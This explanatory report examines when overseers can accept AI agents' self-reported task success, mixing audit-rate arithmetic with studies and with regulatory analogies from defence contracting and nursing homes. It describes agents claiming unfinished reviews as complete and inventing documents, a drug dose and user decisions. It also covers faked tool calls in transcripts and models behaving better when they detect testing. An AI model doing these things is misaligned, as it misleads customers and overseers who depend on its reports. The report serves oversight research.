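# When overseers can rely on AI systems to certify their own task success

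## What an overseer decides when an AI system reports success

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it search a database, edit files, send messages or move money on someone's behalf. It usually ends a task by reporting how the task went, in a sentence to the person who asked or in a status field that another program reads. People often have little other evidence of what happened. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action of a coding agent, so its report often becomes the main account of what it did.

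*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and sent a $686 refund to the customer's card, though the database has no record of this. Nothing has crashed and no error message appears, so the customer thinks the matter is settled and the airline's staff have no reason to check until a complaint arrives. Companies are now giving agents this kind of work. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers new refund-handling agents from Amazon's cloud business.

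The message to the customer is a *success claim*, a statement in words or in a status field that the agent has completed a task. The *overseer* is the person, firm or regulator who must decide whether to act on the claim. *Self-certification* is an arrangement in which a party reports its own success or compliance, and the report takes effect unless someone challenges it.

The airline can accept the claim and close the ticket, check the payments database first, or check only a share of all refund claims and use the results to decide how to treat the rest. Checking a claim against evidence that the agent did not write is an *audit*, and the share of claims checked is the *audit rate*. The database is an *independent record* of the outcome because the payment system, not the agent, produces its entries.

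Manufacturers have long used sampling as a compromise between testing everything and testing nothing. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, traces its spread to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but without any testing, some might have failed in battle. Checking a refund claim doesn't destroy it, but the handbook's other two reasons for sampling still apply: checking everything may cost too much or take too long. If the airline audits one refund claim in twenty, the other nineteen customers get no direct protection, but the airline gets evidence about how often claims of that kind are false. That evidence is fair only if the airline uses *report-independent audits*, which are chosen at random, whatever the report says. An airline that audited only the hesitant reports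 would learn nothing about the confident ones.

### Where false claims come from

The refund case is a *false success*, a failed task that the agent reported as a success. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, study a related fault, the *overclaim*, which is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened. An agent that skips half the files, claims to have read them all and still reaches the right answer has overclaimed without a false success. The two often coincide. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, paraphrases one user who found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged while reporting otherwise.

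Neither definition mentions motive, and false claims have at least three different sources.

Some false reports of success are honest errors. Yang and colleagues describe an agent asked to repair a database that kept reporting missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said that this ensured they would exist, but the user restarted the server and saw the same errors. The agent discovered only when challenged that its routine discarded every command, because each block of commands began with a comment. Telling agents to check their work may not help much with such errors, since they already do. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents working at a command line tried to verify a finished solution 99.5 percent of the time on average. The errors they found were usually real, but many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only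 about half of the errors they had correctly found.

A second source is a trained tendency to look successful. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay drawn mostly from one researcher's work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, calls this "apparent-success-seeking". In one example, an agent ran a script to set up new machines and reported that the task was done even though the script had printed errors. In another, the researcher let an agent stop only after it output a set sentence certifying that it had finished the task and gone through a checklist. The agent sometimes output this sentence when it was false.

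Smyth and colleagues explain how training could produce this. On easy tasks, doing the work and reporting it done go together. As tasks get harder or more tedious, the work takes more effort but claiming success does not, and a grader who cannot tell real success from a false claim will reward both. A report that admits a gap may even score lower than one that hides it. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

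Deliberately misleading reports of success are harder to document. Redwood Research had not seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way, and suspects habit and something like motivated reasoning. However, the same essay calls the false checklist sentence "clearly a lie", so the distinction is not sharp. The closest thing to direct evidence is an incident that Smyth and colleagues recount from METR, which evaluates frontier models. Agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts tried out ways of tampering with them, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Those agents were gaming an evaluation, so the incident doesn't show how often a deployed agent lies about refunds, but it does show that an agent's own log can be false as well as its report.

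Behaviour alone often doesn't distinguish these sources. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that navigate and handle objects, found models reporting success after making no progress at all. The models may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, and the test could not show which. Redwood Research ran into the same difficulty. When asked directly whether it had completed the full instructions, a model would typically admit at once that it had not. The model therefore had access to this information, but whether it used the information when writing the original report is unknown.

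Much of what the airline can do works whatever caused the agent's false claim. A database lookup finds the missing refund, and a random audit counts false claims. Remedies that act on the agent do depend on the cause. A blunt follow-up question helps if the agent habitually oversells, but an agent that has misread the database will repeat its mistake, and a deceptive one will repeat its lie. Better testing tools help with honest error, and changes to training rewards address the habit of overselling. Penalties work only if the agent, or the developer behind it, responds to them. Comparing the report with the agent's log catches overclaims unless the agent has falsified the log too. Overseers usually cannot tell the causes apart, so they should begin with the remedies that do not depend on them.

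### How often a claim is false

An overseer who receives a success claim doesn't know whether the task failed, so they need the *claim error rate*, the share of success claims that are false. This rate is easy to confuse with the *false-success rate*, the share of failed tasks that the agent reports as successes.

Let *s* be the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds and *r* its false-success rate, and suppose that it claims every real success. Then a share *s* of all tasks yields true claims, a share (1 − *s*)*r* yields false ones, and

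claim error rate = (1 − *s*)*r* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*)

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and reports 45 percent of its failures as successes. Out of 1,000 tasks, it succeeds on 800 and fails on 200, and it reports 90 of those failures as successes. The overseer receives 890 success reports, of which 90, or about 10 percent, are false. If the same agent attempts 1,000 harder tasks and succeeds on 35 percent of them, it makes 350 true reports of success and about 293 false ones, so about 46 percent are false. The agent misreports the same share of its failures in both cases, but its success reports are much less reliable on the harder tasks because it fails more often.

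These inputs are realistic. In Advani's airline data, from a simulated customer-service test, agents completed 1,404 of 1,797 tasks, or 78 percent, and 45 percent of the failures were false successes. That gives a claim error rate of about 11 percent. Another 17 percent of the failures ended in a message too ambiguous to classify. If customers read all of those messages as success, the rate rises to about 15 percent. False-success rates vary widely between models and settings, so 45 percent is not a reliable estimate for a new deployment.

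The assumption that agents claim every real success can also fail. In *Done, But Not Sure*, one model reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them. Unclaimed successes reduce the number of true claims without changing the number of false ones. If the 80 percent agent above claimed only half of its successes, its claim error rate would rise from 10 to about 18 percent.

A single rate for all claims is also needlessly crude when the agent attaches a confidence to each. The usefulness of that confidence depends on its calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If it is perfect, 80 percent of the tasks given 80 percent confidence succeed. *Discrimination* is how well the confidence ranks successes above failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly drawn success has a higher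 confidence than a randomly drawn failure, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. At 0.5, the confidence signal is worthless, and a reviewer has no basis for choosing which outputs to skip (Ahuja, 2026, *The Checking Problem*).

### When to skip the check

Accepting a claim unchecked costs, on average, the claim error rate times the loss from a false claim. Checking it costs whatever the check costs. So the basic acceptance rule is to skip the check when

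claim error rate × loss from a false claim < cost of checking

With a $5 check and a $200 loss, the threshold is 5/200, or 2.5 percent. The agent with the 10 percent claim error rate exceeds it, and each unchecked claim carries an expected loss of about $20, four times the price of the check. To fall below the threshold, the agent would have to succeed on about 95 percent of tasks, or keep its 80 percent success rate and report only about one failure in ten as a success. The decision also depends on the size of the loss. If a false claim cost only $30, the overseer should accept the agent's claims on the easier work (expected loss about $3) and check them on the harder work (about $14).

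The rule comes from manufacturing. W. Edwards Deming, the quality-control statistician, set it out for incoming parts, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of his examples. A television maker tested every incoming circuit at 30 cents each. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so testing was worthwhile only if more than 1 percent of circuits were bad. Only 0.015 percent were, so the testing wasted almost 30 cents a circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them. At a department store, one transaction in a thousand contained a mistake. Each mistake cost $500 to correct later and a check cost 25 cents, so it was worth checking every transaction. Deming's answer is always to check either every item or none, because when every item carries the same risk, the check is either worth its cost for all of them or for none.

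That result leans on three assumptions, and agents strain each of them.

The basic rule assumes a perfect check. The *detection probability* is the chance that an audit of a false claim finds it to be false. If it is one half, the threshold in the $5 example doubles to 5 percent, because each check prevents only half as much loss. The higher threshold reflects a less effective check and doesn't mean the claims are safer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) accounts for imperfect checks by treating a check as a search that may stop before it finds anything. If finding a defect takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it wastes 600, then checking is worthwhile above an error rate of about 0.85 percent. This calculation subtracts the repair time from the time lost to a miss, because someone has to do the repair either way. The loss in the basic rule should likewise be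 the extra cost of learning about a failure late.

It also assumes a known loss. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, accepts Deming's logic but objects that the loss from letting a defect through is hard to assess because most of it is damage to reputation. The airline's loss is probably the complaint, the staff time, and a customer who may not come back, rather than the $686, which it still has and still owes. The customer bears part of the loss too, so an airline that counts only its own losses will check too little. In the coding case, Yang and colleagues found that dealing with a false or unsupported claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures leave out the developer's own time between messages and cover only claims that a user noticed and challenged.

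The assumption most likely to fail is that the error rate is stable. A new model version or a harder mix of tasks can change it suddenly, as in the drop from 80 to 35 percent success described above. SPC for Excel warns that even "no inspection" means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process remains in control. Papadakis applied Deming's criterion to manufacturing cases and found that in several of them the process never became good enough for full inspection to stop. Underestimating the error rate can also waste more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, when the true error rate is above about 8.5 percent, a worker who believes it to be ten times lower loses 33.5 minutes per task once the time spent on missed defects is counted. A worker who believes it to be ten times higher than it is loses about 7 minutes. An overseer who is unsure of the rate should therefore lean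 towards checking.

Unlike circuits, taxpayers can change their behavior in response to the inspection policy, and so might an AI agent whose training rewarded good-looking reports. Regulators still accept self-reports from taxpayers, factories and contractors, because inspecting all of them would cost too much and they know the most about their own affairs. Overseers of AI agents are in much the same position, so they can learn from what went wrong for regulators and how regulators responded.

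## How often AI agents report success they have not achieved

The acceptance rule depends on the claim error rate, but published rates of false reporting range from about 2 percent to over 80 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which denominator they used. An overseer who wants to use a published rate needs to know how the test worked and how the researchers decided that a report was false.

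### Long reviews that agents leave unfinished

Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test agents on long but feasible work. In each scenario, an agent reviews a folder of files and reports how it did the job. The five scenarios are turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security flaws, reviewing the configuration of cloud infrastructure, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to ship. The files always fit within the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so every agent could have read them all. Twelve models attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, leaving 1,140 runs.

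Smyth and colleagues used the log of each agent's actions to determine which files it had touched. They counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file reached the agent, so an agent that saw one line of a long file got credit for the whole file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9 percent of runs. A separate model compared each report with the list of untouched files. In 52.8 percent of the incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading, which gives their headline figure of 80.4 percent. In the remaining fifth of incomplete runs, the agent admitted the gap.

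AI agents also report false success outside the laboratory. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a user who asked Claude Code to check and fix 80 files. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11.

The 80.4 percent is a share of incomplete runs, so it works like a false-success rate. If every agent that touched all the files also said so, there would be 366 true claims of a complete review and 409 false ones, a claim error rate of about 53 percent. The rate rises to 63 percent if the overseer also takes silence about gaps as a claim of completeness. This choice matters a great deal for some models. Grok-4.6 made only eight explicit false claims in 100 runs but did not mention the gap in another 54. On the same assumption, its claim error rate is 31 percent for explicit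 claims, the lowest of the twelve models, and 78 percent if silence counts. A rule for accepting reports therefore has to specify whether silence about gaps counts as a claim of completeness.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files to see whether the false claims concealed anything important. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 percent of the defects, compared with 32.4 percent for agents that had touched every file. The difference is presumably due to the unread material. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8 percent of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more defects (76.8 percent), but their users at least knew that the review had gaps. Since even agents that had touched every file missed about a third of the defects, a truthful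 report that an agent looked at every file does not show that it found every defect.

These rates describe demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with evidence spread across several files, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. In 1,200 further runs, they also tested a remedy, telling some agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are additional copies that the main agent directs. More of the delegated reviews covered every file, but when one was still incomplete, the report omitted this in 83 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model.

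### Customer service and personal apps

The airline's refund problem is closer to Advani's data, which covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. A program judged success by comparing the final state of the database with the state the task called for, regardless of what the agent said. Advani then sorted the closing messages of failed tasks by searching for phrases that assert completion or admit failure. A human reader agreed with this sorting in 91.5 percent of a sample of 200.

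False successes made up 47 percent of failures in retail tasks and 45 percent in airline tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result. Under the assumptions that gave airline agents a claim error rate of about 11 percent, the retail rate is 12 percent, with about 421 false claims and 3,134 true ones. If retail customers took every ambiguous message as a report of success, the rate would be 17 percent.

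These rates are averages across models that differ widely. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13 percent of its failures, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 percent. If both models succeeded on 78 percent of tasks, as the airline agents did overall, their claim error rates would be about 3.5 and 18 percent. With a $5 check and a $30 loss, checking saves money when the claim error rate is above about 17 percent, so the airline would check the Qwen agent's claims and accept GPT-5.2's. If it had used the pooled rate of 11 percent, it would have accepted both.

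Advani's other dataset, AppWorld, uses older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder), so its rates are a poor guide to current agents. Agents carried out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and then wrote "success" or "fail" in a status field, while separate tests checked the outcome. Of 1,879 failed tasks with a status, agents had marked 1,425, or 75.8 percent, as successes. Advani left out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome, so their status field showed only that the agent had stopped.

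The AppWorld agents also reported 88.2 percent of their failures on the easiest tasks as successes, compared with 70.1 percent on the hardest. Their claims of success may still be more reliable on easy tasks, because they fail less often on them.

### Tasks that agents cannot complete

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks, each sabotaged in a mundane way so that the agent could not honestly succeed. In some, the tool for reading files was broken, or the attached file did not contain the answer. In others, the agent could not open the file the user named, but there was a readable file with a similar name beside it. In the rest, the agent was asked to download a document without a download tool, and in some of these the document did not exist.

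GPT-5 graded the final reports by a lenient standard. It counted a report as honest if the report mentioned the failure or disclosed the real source of the answer, and an invented file as honest if the file contained any hint that it was synthetic. On average, agents failed to report the problem in 62.5 percent of tasks with a broken reading tool and 76.4 percent of those with an irrelevant file. When the document did not exist, they invented a copy and passed it off as the original in 45 percent of tasks. In one log, an agent searched for a drug's dose, recorded "Dose found: None" and then gave the user a specific dose.

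Since no task was feasible, any claim of success was false. The experiment therefore measures only how agents report failure and cannot show how often success claims are false in ordinary work. The figures are most useful to an overseer whose agents often encounter broken tools or missing files. Another limitation is that the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Small changes in the set-up could greatly affect how often models left failures unreported. Many of the instructions required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement, the share of unreported failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for a DeepSeek model and from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi K2. An overseer who requires a machine-readable answer should therefore make sure the format allows "I could not do this". Explicit instructions not to guess and to report problems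 also helped, but the three models tested still failed to comply in 25 to 50 percent of tasks. When Guo and colleagues presented the work in 2026, they added a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. It cut unreported failures from 92.5 to 25 percent when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5 to 87.5 percent when the download tool was missing.

### Rates in everyday coding

The figures from field data are much lower. In an analysis of 8,600 real coding-agent sessions, researchers found severe overselling of success in 1.8 percent of the sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset. Claude Opus 5 read each transcript and looked for statements that would give a reasonable user too favourable a picture of the work. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each flag of severe overselling.

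A false statement counted as "severe" only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as untested code going into production. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and saved them as a record of what the user had decided. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" even though it had no way to see the page the link was on. That counted as overselling but not as severe, so the 1.8 percent figure leaves out an unknown amount of ordinary exaggeration.

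Smyth and colleagues cite a larger field study by Tang and colleagues, who examined 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58 percent of the misalignment episodes they found. False reporting is therefore a common form of misbehaviour, but the figure does not measure how often users will encounter it, because it is a share of misalignment episodes rather than of all sessions.

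Much of the gap between field and benchmark rates disappears once the rates have the same denominator.

| Data | What counts as false | Published rate | Share of all tasks or sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues, file reviews | A false claim of full coverage, or silence about a gap | 80.4% of incomplete reviews | 54.6% |
| Advani, all customer service | A false statement of completion | 35.6% of failures | 6.2% |
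| Guo and colleagues, broken reading tool | An answer that does not mention the failure | 62.5% of tasks, all impossible | 62.5% |
| SWE-chat coding sessions | Severe overselling | 1.8% of sessions | 1.8% |

Converted to a share of all tasks, Advani's 36 percent is about three and a half times the field rate, rather than twenty times. The field rate's severity threshold could explain the remaining difference, since Advani counted every false claim of completion, however little harm it did.

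The two high figures in the last column depend more on the choice of tasks. Guo and colleagues made every task impossible, and Smyth and colleagues designed reviews that agents would be tempted to cut short. Real coding sessions include much easy work, often with a user present who can ask questions. If an agent succeeds on 95 percent of its tasks and misreports 80 percent of its failures, about the rate in OverclaimBench, its claim error rate is only 4 percent. An agent can therefore have a low rate of false claims in the field even if it misreports most of its failures.

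The labelling method can also raise or lower the measured rate. A database check finds a missing refund even when nothing in the conversation hints at a problem. A model that reads only the transcript will miss that failure, but it can catch an agent that claims to have run tests it never ran, even if the code works. The field figure is therefore closer to a count of overclaims than of false successes.

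For a new deployment, an overseer can get a starting estimate by putting a false-success rate from a similar benchmark into the formula, along with the agent's success rate on the overseer's own tasks. Audits can then correct the estimate. The 1.8 percent figure is a poor substitute for the benchmark rate because it counts only severe cases and doesn't reflect how hard the overseer's tasks are.

### Habit or limited ability

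Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research essay on apparent-success-seeking, doubts that the models are pursuing a single hidden goal. He thinks poor grading of hard tasks has left them with a mix of drives and rules of thumb that make work look successful. In his experience, this behavior is worst on tasks that are difficult, large or hard to check with a program.

One of Greenblatt's examples shows how a report can mislead without an outright lie. He asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets one job proceed while another waits. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed, and the agent described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. Greenblatt also noticed that agents tended to skip the parts of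 a task that were tricky and whose absence would not be obvious, a pattern that random mistakes would not produce.

Greenblatt does not say how many tasks went well. He says his use is unusual because his agents run unattended for long periods on very hard problems. He expects far fewer such failures when someone works closely with an agent on standard software tasks.

The rival explanation is that the models are not yet capable enough. An agent may lose track of what it has done, misunderstand a requirement or fail to see that a shortcut defeats the purpose of the task. Greenblatt accepts that such limitations could partly explain many of his examples. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of context, and this was less of a problem with Opus 4.6, largely because its context window is five times as large.

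Limited ability does not seem to fully explain why agents misreport unfinished work, since Smyth and colleagues did not find that stronger models report it more honestly. Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47 percent of its runs, compared with 25 percent for the smaller Sonnet 5. But when reviews were incomplete, the two models' reports were misleading in 75 and 83 percent of cases, respectively. Opus 5 covered fewer files than Fable 5, yet its rate was lower than both, at 59 percent. The three GPT-5.6 models ranged from 90 to 96 percent, with no improvement from weaker to stronger. Ability seems to affect how often agents leave work unfinished more than how honestly they report it.

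Experiments with DeepSeek's V4 Pro model also suggest that lack of ability alone doesn't explain false reports of success. The model's beliefs about oversight and the grader's competence affected whether it took shortcuts that only looked like success. But it also sometimes used optimistic rough calculations to convince itself that it might have succeeded. Advani saw something similar in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The two explanations therefore overlap, because a model can have a trained bias towards reporting success and also sincerely believe that it succeeded.

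Smyth and colleagues point out that a model may make false claims of success even if training never rewarded them directly. A model trained only on easy tasks could have learned to say that a task was finished rather than to finish it, and the problem would not show until a task was long enough that finishing it required substantial effort. Guo and colleagues suggest a more mundane cause: a tool failure often reaches the agent as a brief line of text, which the agent treats as a glitch and works around.

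Pressure to save money may explain why agents leave work incomplete. In Nolan's article, Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, says that developers train models to be concise because long answers are expensive, and that too much of this training leads models to do less than users asked. That would explain why 69 files went unopened in Russell's example, but not why the agent reported them as done.

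### Whether newer models report more honestly

Developers' own tests give the most encouraging figures. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 describes a test in which models summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2 percent of the time, compared with 3.7 percent for Opus 4.8 and 4.6 percent for Fable 5.

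Yet Fable 5's reports were misleading in 75 percent of its incomplete file reviews. Both figures are shares of cases where there was a failure that should have been disclosed, so the denominator does not explain the sixteenfold difference. The rates most likely differ because the tasks do. In the system-card evaluation, failing tests are conspicuous and the model's only job is to describe the session. In OverclaimBench, the agent has to notice which of many files it never opened and then volunteer this at the end of a long job. An overseer who used the system-card figure to set an audit rate for file reviews would check far too few of them.

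Results from OpenAI's models also suggest that improvement in one setting may not carry over to another. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to the false claims of its o3 model by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. GPT-5, which OpenAI had also trained against deception, never concealed the problem when Guo and colleagues asked it for a document that did not exist, but it did not mention the problem in 62.5 percent of the tasks with a broken reading tool. The later GPT-5.6 models misled in 93.6 percent of their incomplete reviews.

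The newest models do not show a steady trend. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Those flags cover all kinds of misbehaviour, so false success claims may have fallen by more or less than half. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report by The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests found GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen adds that the headline gives no baseline. A doubling from 2 percent would matter much less to an overseer than a doubling from 20 percent.

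Claude Fable 5.2 may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In tentative experiments for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7 percent. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. Fable 5.2 also looked almost perfectly honest on most of peralice's other tests, until a closer look at some flagged runs showed that it had misdescribed its own solutions. Peralice's impression is that it overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

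In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that a model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent of those for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour. If it makes models more honest, as in peralice's experiment, tests that a model can recognise will understate how often it falsely reports success in deployment.

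In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70 percent chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 percent chance that they would almost disappear. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work. He also expected similar behaviour to persist on tasks where even experts disagree about the quality of the result. The evidence so far fits the more cautious part of his forecast. The large measured gains are on failures that are easy to see, while agents' reports on long reviews with easily overlooked gaps are still mostly misleading.

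## How self-reports went wrong in regulated industries

Benchmarks show how agents report their work when little depends on the report. Regulators have decades of experience with firms whose self-reports decide whether they win a contract, attract customers or pay a fine. Some firms have inflated their scores, some have left out bad events, and some have behaved well only while someone was measuring. These practices leave traces in data, and an overseer can look for similar ones in a log of agent reports.

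### Inflated scores in defence contracting

The US Department of Defense buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which keep sensitive military information on their own computers. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, dates the current rules to 2016, when the department began requiring companies with such information to meet 110 security requirements. Each company scores itself against the list. It starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it doesn't meet, down to a minimum of −203, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a running record kept by the compliance vendor Secureframe.

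For eight years, the US government mostly relied on defense contractors to report whether they met its cybersecurity requirements, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the think tank CSIS. In 2019, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. In 2022, the office reviewed ten research contractors and found all ten in violation.

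Ten out of ten is less damning than it sounds, because one gap is enough for a violation. A company with a 99 percent chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would meet all 110 only about a third of the time. An agent's claim to have finished a task with many parts can easily be false for the same reason. An audit of such a claim should therefore record how many parts failed and how much they mattered, as well as whether the claim was strictly true.

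Some gaps were far too large for that excuse. According to the Justice Department's account of a 2025 settlement, the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but the company did not correct its entry until June 2023.

The department's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it set up in 2020 and simplified after companies complained about cost and complexity. The Department of Defense's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), was meant to verify that contractors had put the required protections in place. Companies holding the more sensitive defence information would need a visit from an accredited private assessor every three years. The assessor would read policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of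 the protections. The first phase, which began on November 10, 2025, required only self-assessments, and the department planned to bring in the private assessors a year later.

On July 13, 2026, the War Department suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* quotes the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, on "prohibitive compliance costs", especially for small businesses. SecurityWeek reported that officials also cited a shortage of approved assessors.

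The cost argument confuses the cost of assessment with the cost of security itself. The department relied on figures from the Small Business Administration that put the cost to a company at about $593,800 with outside certification and $388,600 with self-assessment. On those figures, self-assessment would still cost about two-thirds as much. CSIS notes that the department's own estimate for an outside assessment of a small company was about $102,000, of which the assessor would receive roughly $31,000. Much of the remaining cost that companies complain about is for security measures they should have had since 2017. An overseer of AI agents would make the same mistake by counting the time spent fixing bugs as part of the audit that found them.

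The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. The review drew more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*. Davies acknowledged in September that the department still had to work out how to prove that contractors follow the rules. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of that reporting, lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for overlapping certifications and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. The department had not approved any of these options or set a new date. In the meantime, it relies on self-assessments and a few government spot checks.

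In a survey published in August 2026, the market research firm Merrill Research questioned 302 US defense contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to such companies and presumably paid for the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reports that the average self-score rose from +33 in 2025 to +51. Over the same year, the share of contractors who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 89 to 65 percent. Only 1 percent thought they were completely ready for certification.

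CyberSheath gains from contractors' doubts, and the survey didn't compare scores with outside assessments, so it can't show that the scores are inflated. Contractors may have become less confident because they now understand the requirements better. They can also be sure of a very low score more easily than a middling one. In 2024, when 94 percent were confident, the average score was −12, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Still, in the survey that followed the start of the self-assessment phase, when scores began to determine who could bid, scores rose and confidence fell, as would be expected if contractors were inflating their scores.

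The form itself may add to the pressure. *CMMC Phase II Rollout Suspension*, a guide from the consultancy BDO, explains that the newer CMMC form disables its submit button if a company scores below 88 or has certain serious gaps open. The average contractor in the survey scored 51, too low to submit the form. A company that needs the status to win work must either fix its systems or score itself more generously. If many companies score themselves more generously, their scores should bunch at 88 or just above.

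The same bunching could appear in an agent's confidence scores. Suppose the airline lets its agent close any ticket when the agent reports at least 90 percent confidence, and sends the rest to staff. The airline should keep the scores from before it introduced this rule. If reports of 85 percent then become rare and reports of 91 percent become common, though the tasks haven't changed, the agent is probably rounding up. Audits can confirm this by showing that tasks reported at 91 percent succeed about as often as tasks the agent used to report at 85. An agent whose required answer format leaves no room to admit failure is in much the same position as a contractor facing a disabled submit button.

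Self-assessments can be inflated without anyone lying. CMMC's accreditation body, The Cyber AB (2026), had to meet the 110 requirements itself and admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since the security staff who do the scoring report to managers who may see every gap as poor performance. The Cyber AB depends on outside assessment for its existence, so its verdict that self-assessment has failed should carry somewhat less weight. Its account of its own mistakes is more persuasive because it is embarrassing. The pressure on its staff resembles the pressure that Smyth and colleagues suspect exists in AI training.

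### Falls that nursing homes did not report

An unreported event is harder to investigate than a high score, because there is no report to question and the investigator has to start from another record.

American nursing homes fill in a standard assessment for each resident, which asks about falls that caused a major injury. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, uses the answers to publish each home's fall rate on a website for families choosing a home, so a home looks better if it leaves a fall out. In 2025 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared these assessments with hospitals' Medicare bills for residents who had gone to hospital with a major injury from a fall. Nursing homes had not reported 43 percent of those falls.

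Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry had made a similar comparison in 2020, using about 150,000 falls between 2011 and 2015, and found 42.5 percent missing. Years of publishing the rates had evidently not fixed the problem. If 43 percent of events are missing, the true number is about 1.75 times the reported one. The missing reports also made the ranking of homes unreliable, because the inspector general found that the homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to report their falls. Families who picked a home for its low rate may have picked one that left many falls unreported.

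Some of these omissions were probably clerical. A nurse may not have learned what the hospital found, or may have misunderstood what counts as a major injury. The comparison can't separate those cases from concealment, but the published rate is wrong either way. The comparison worked because hospitals have their own reason to record injuries, which is to get paid. It could not detect unreported falls that never led to a hospital bill or that happened to people outside the Medicare data.

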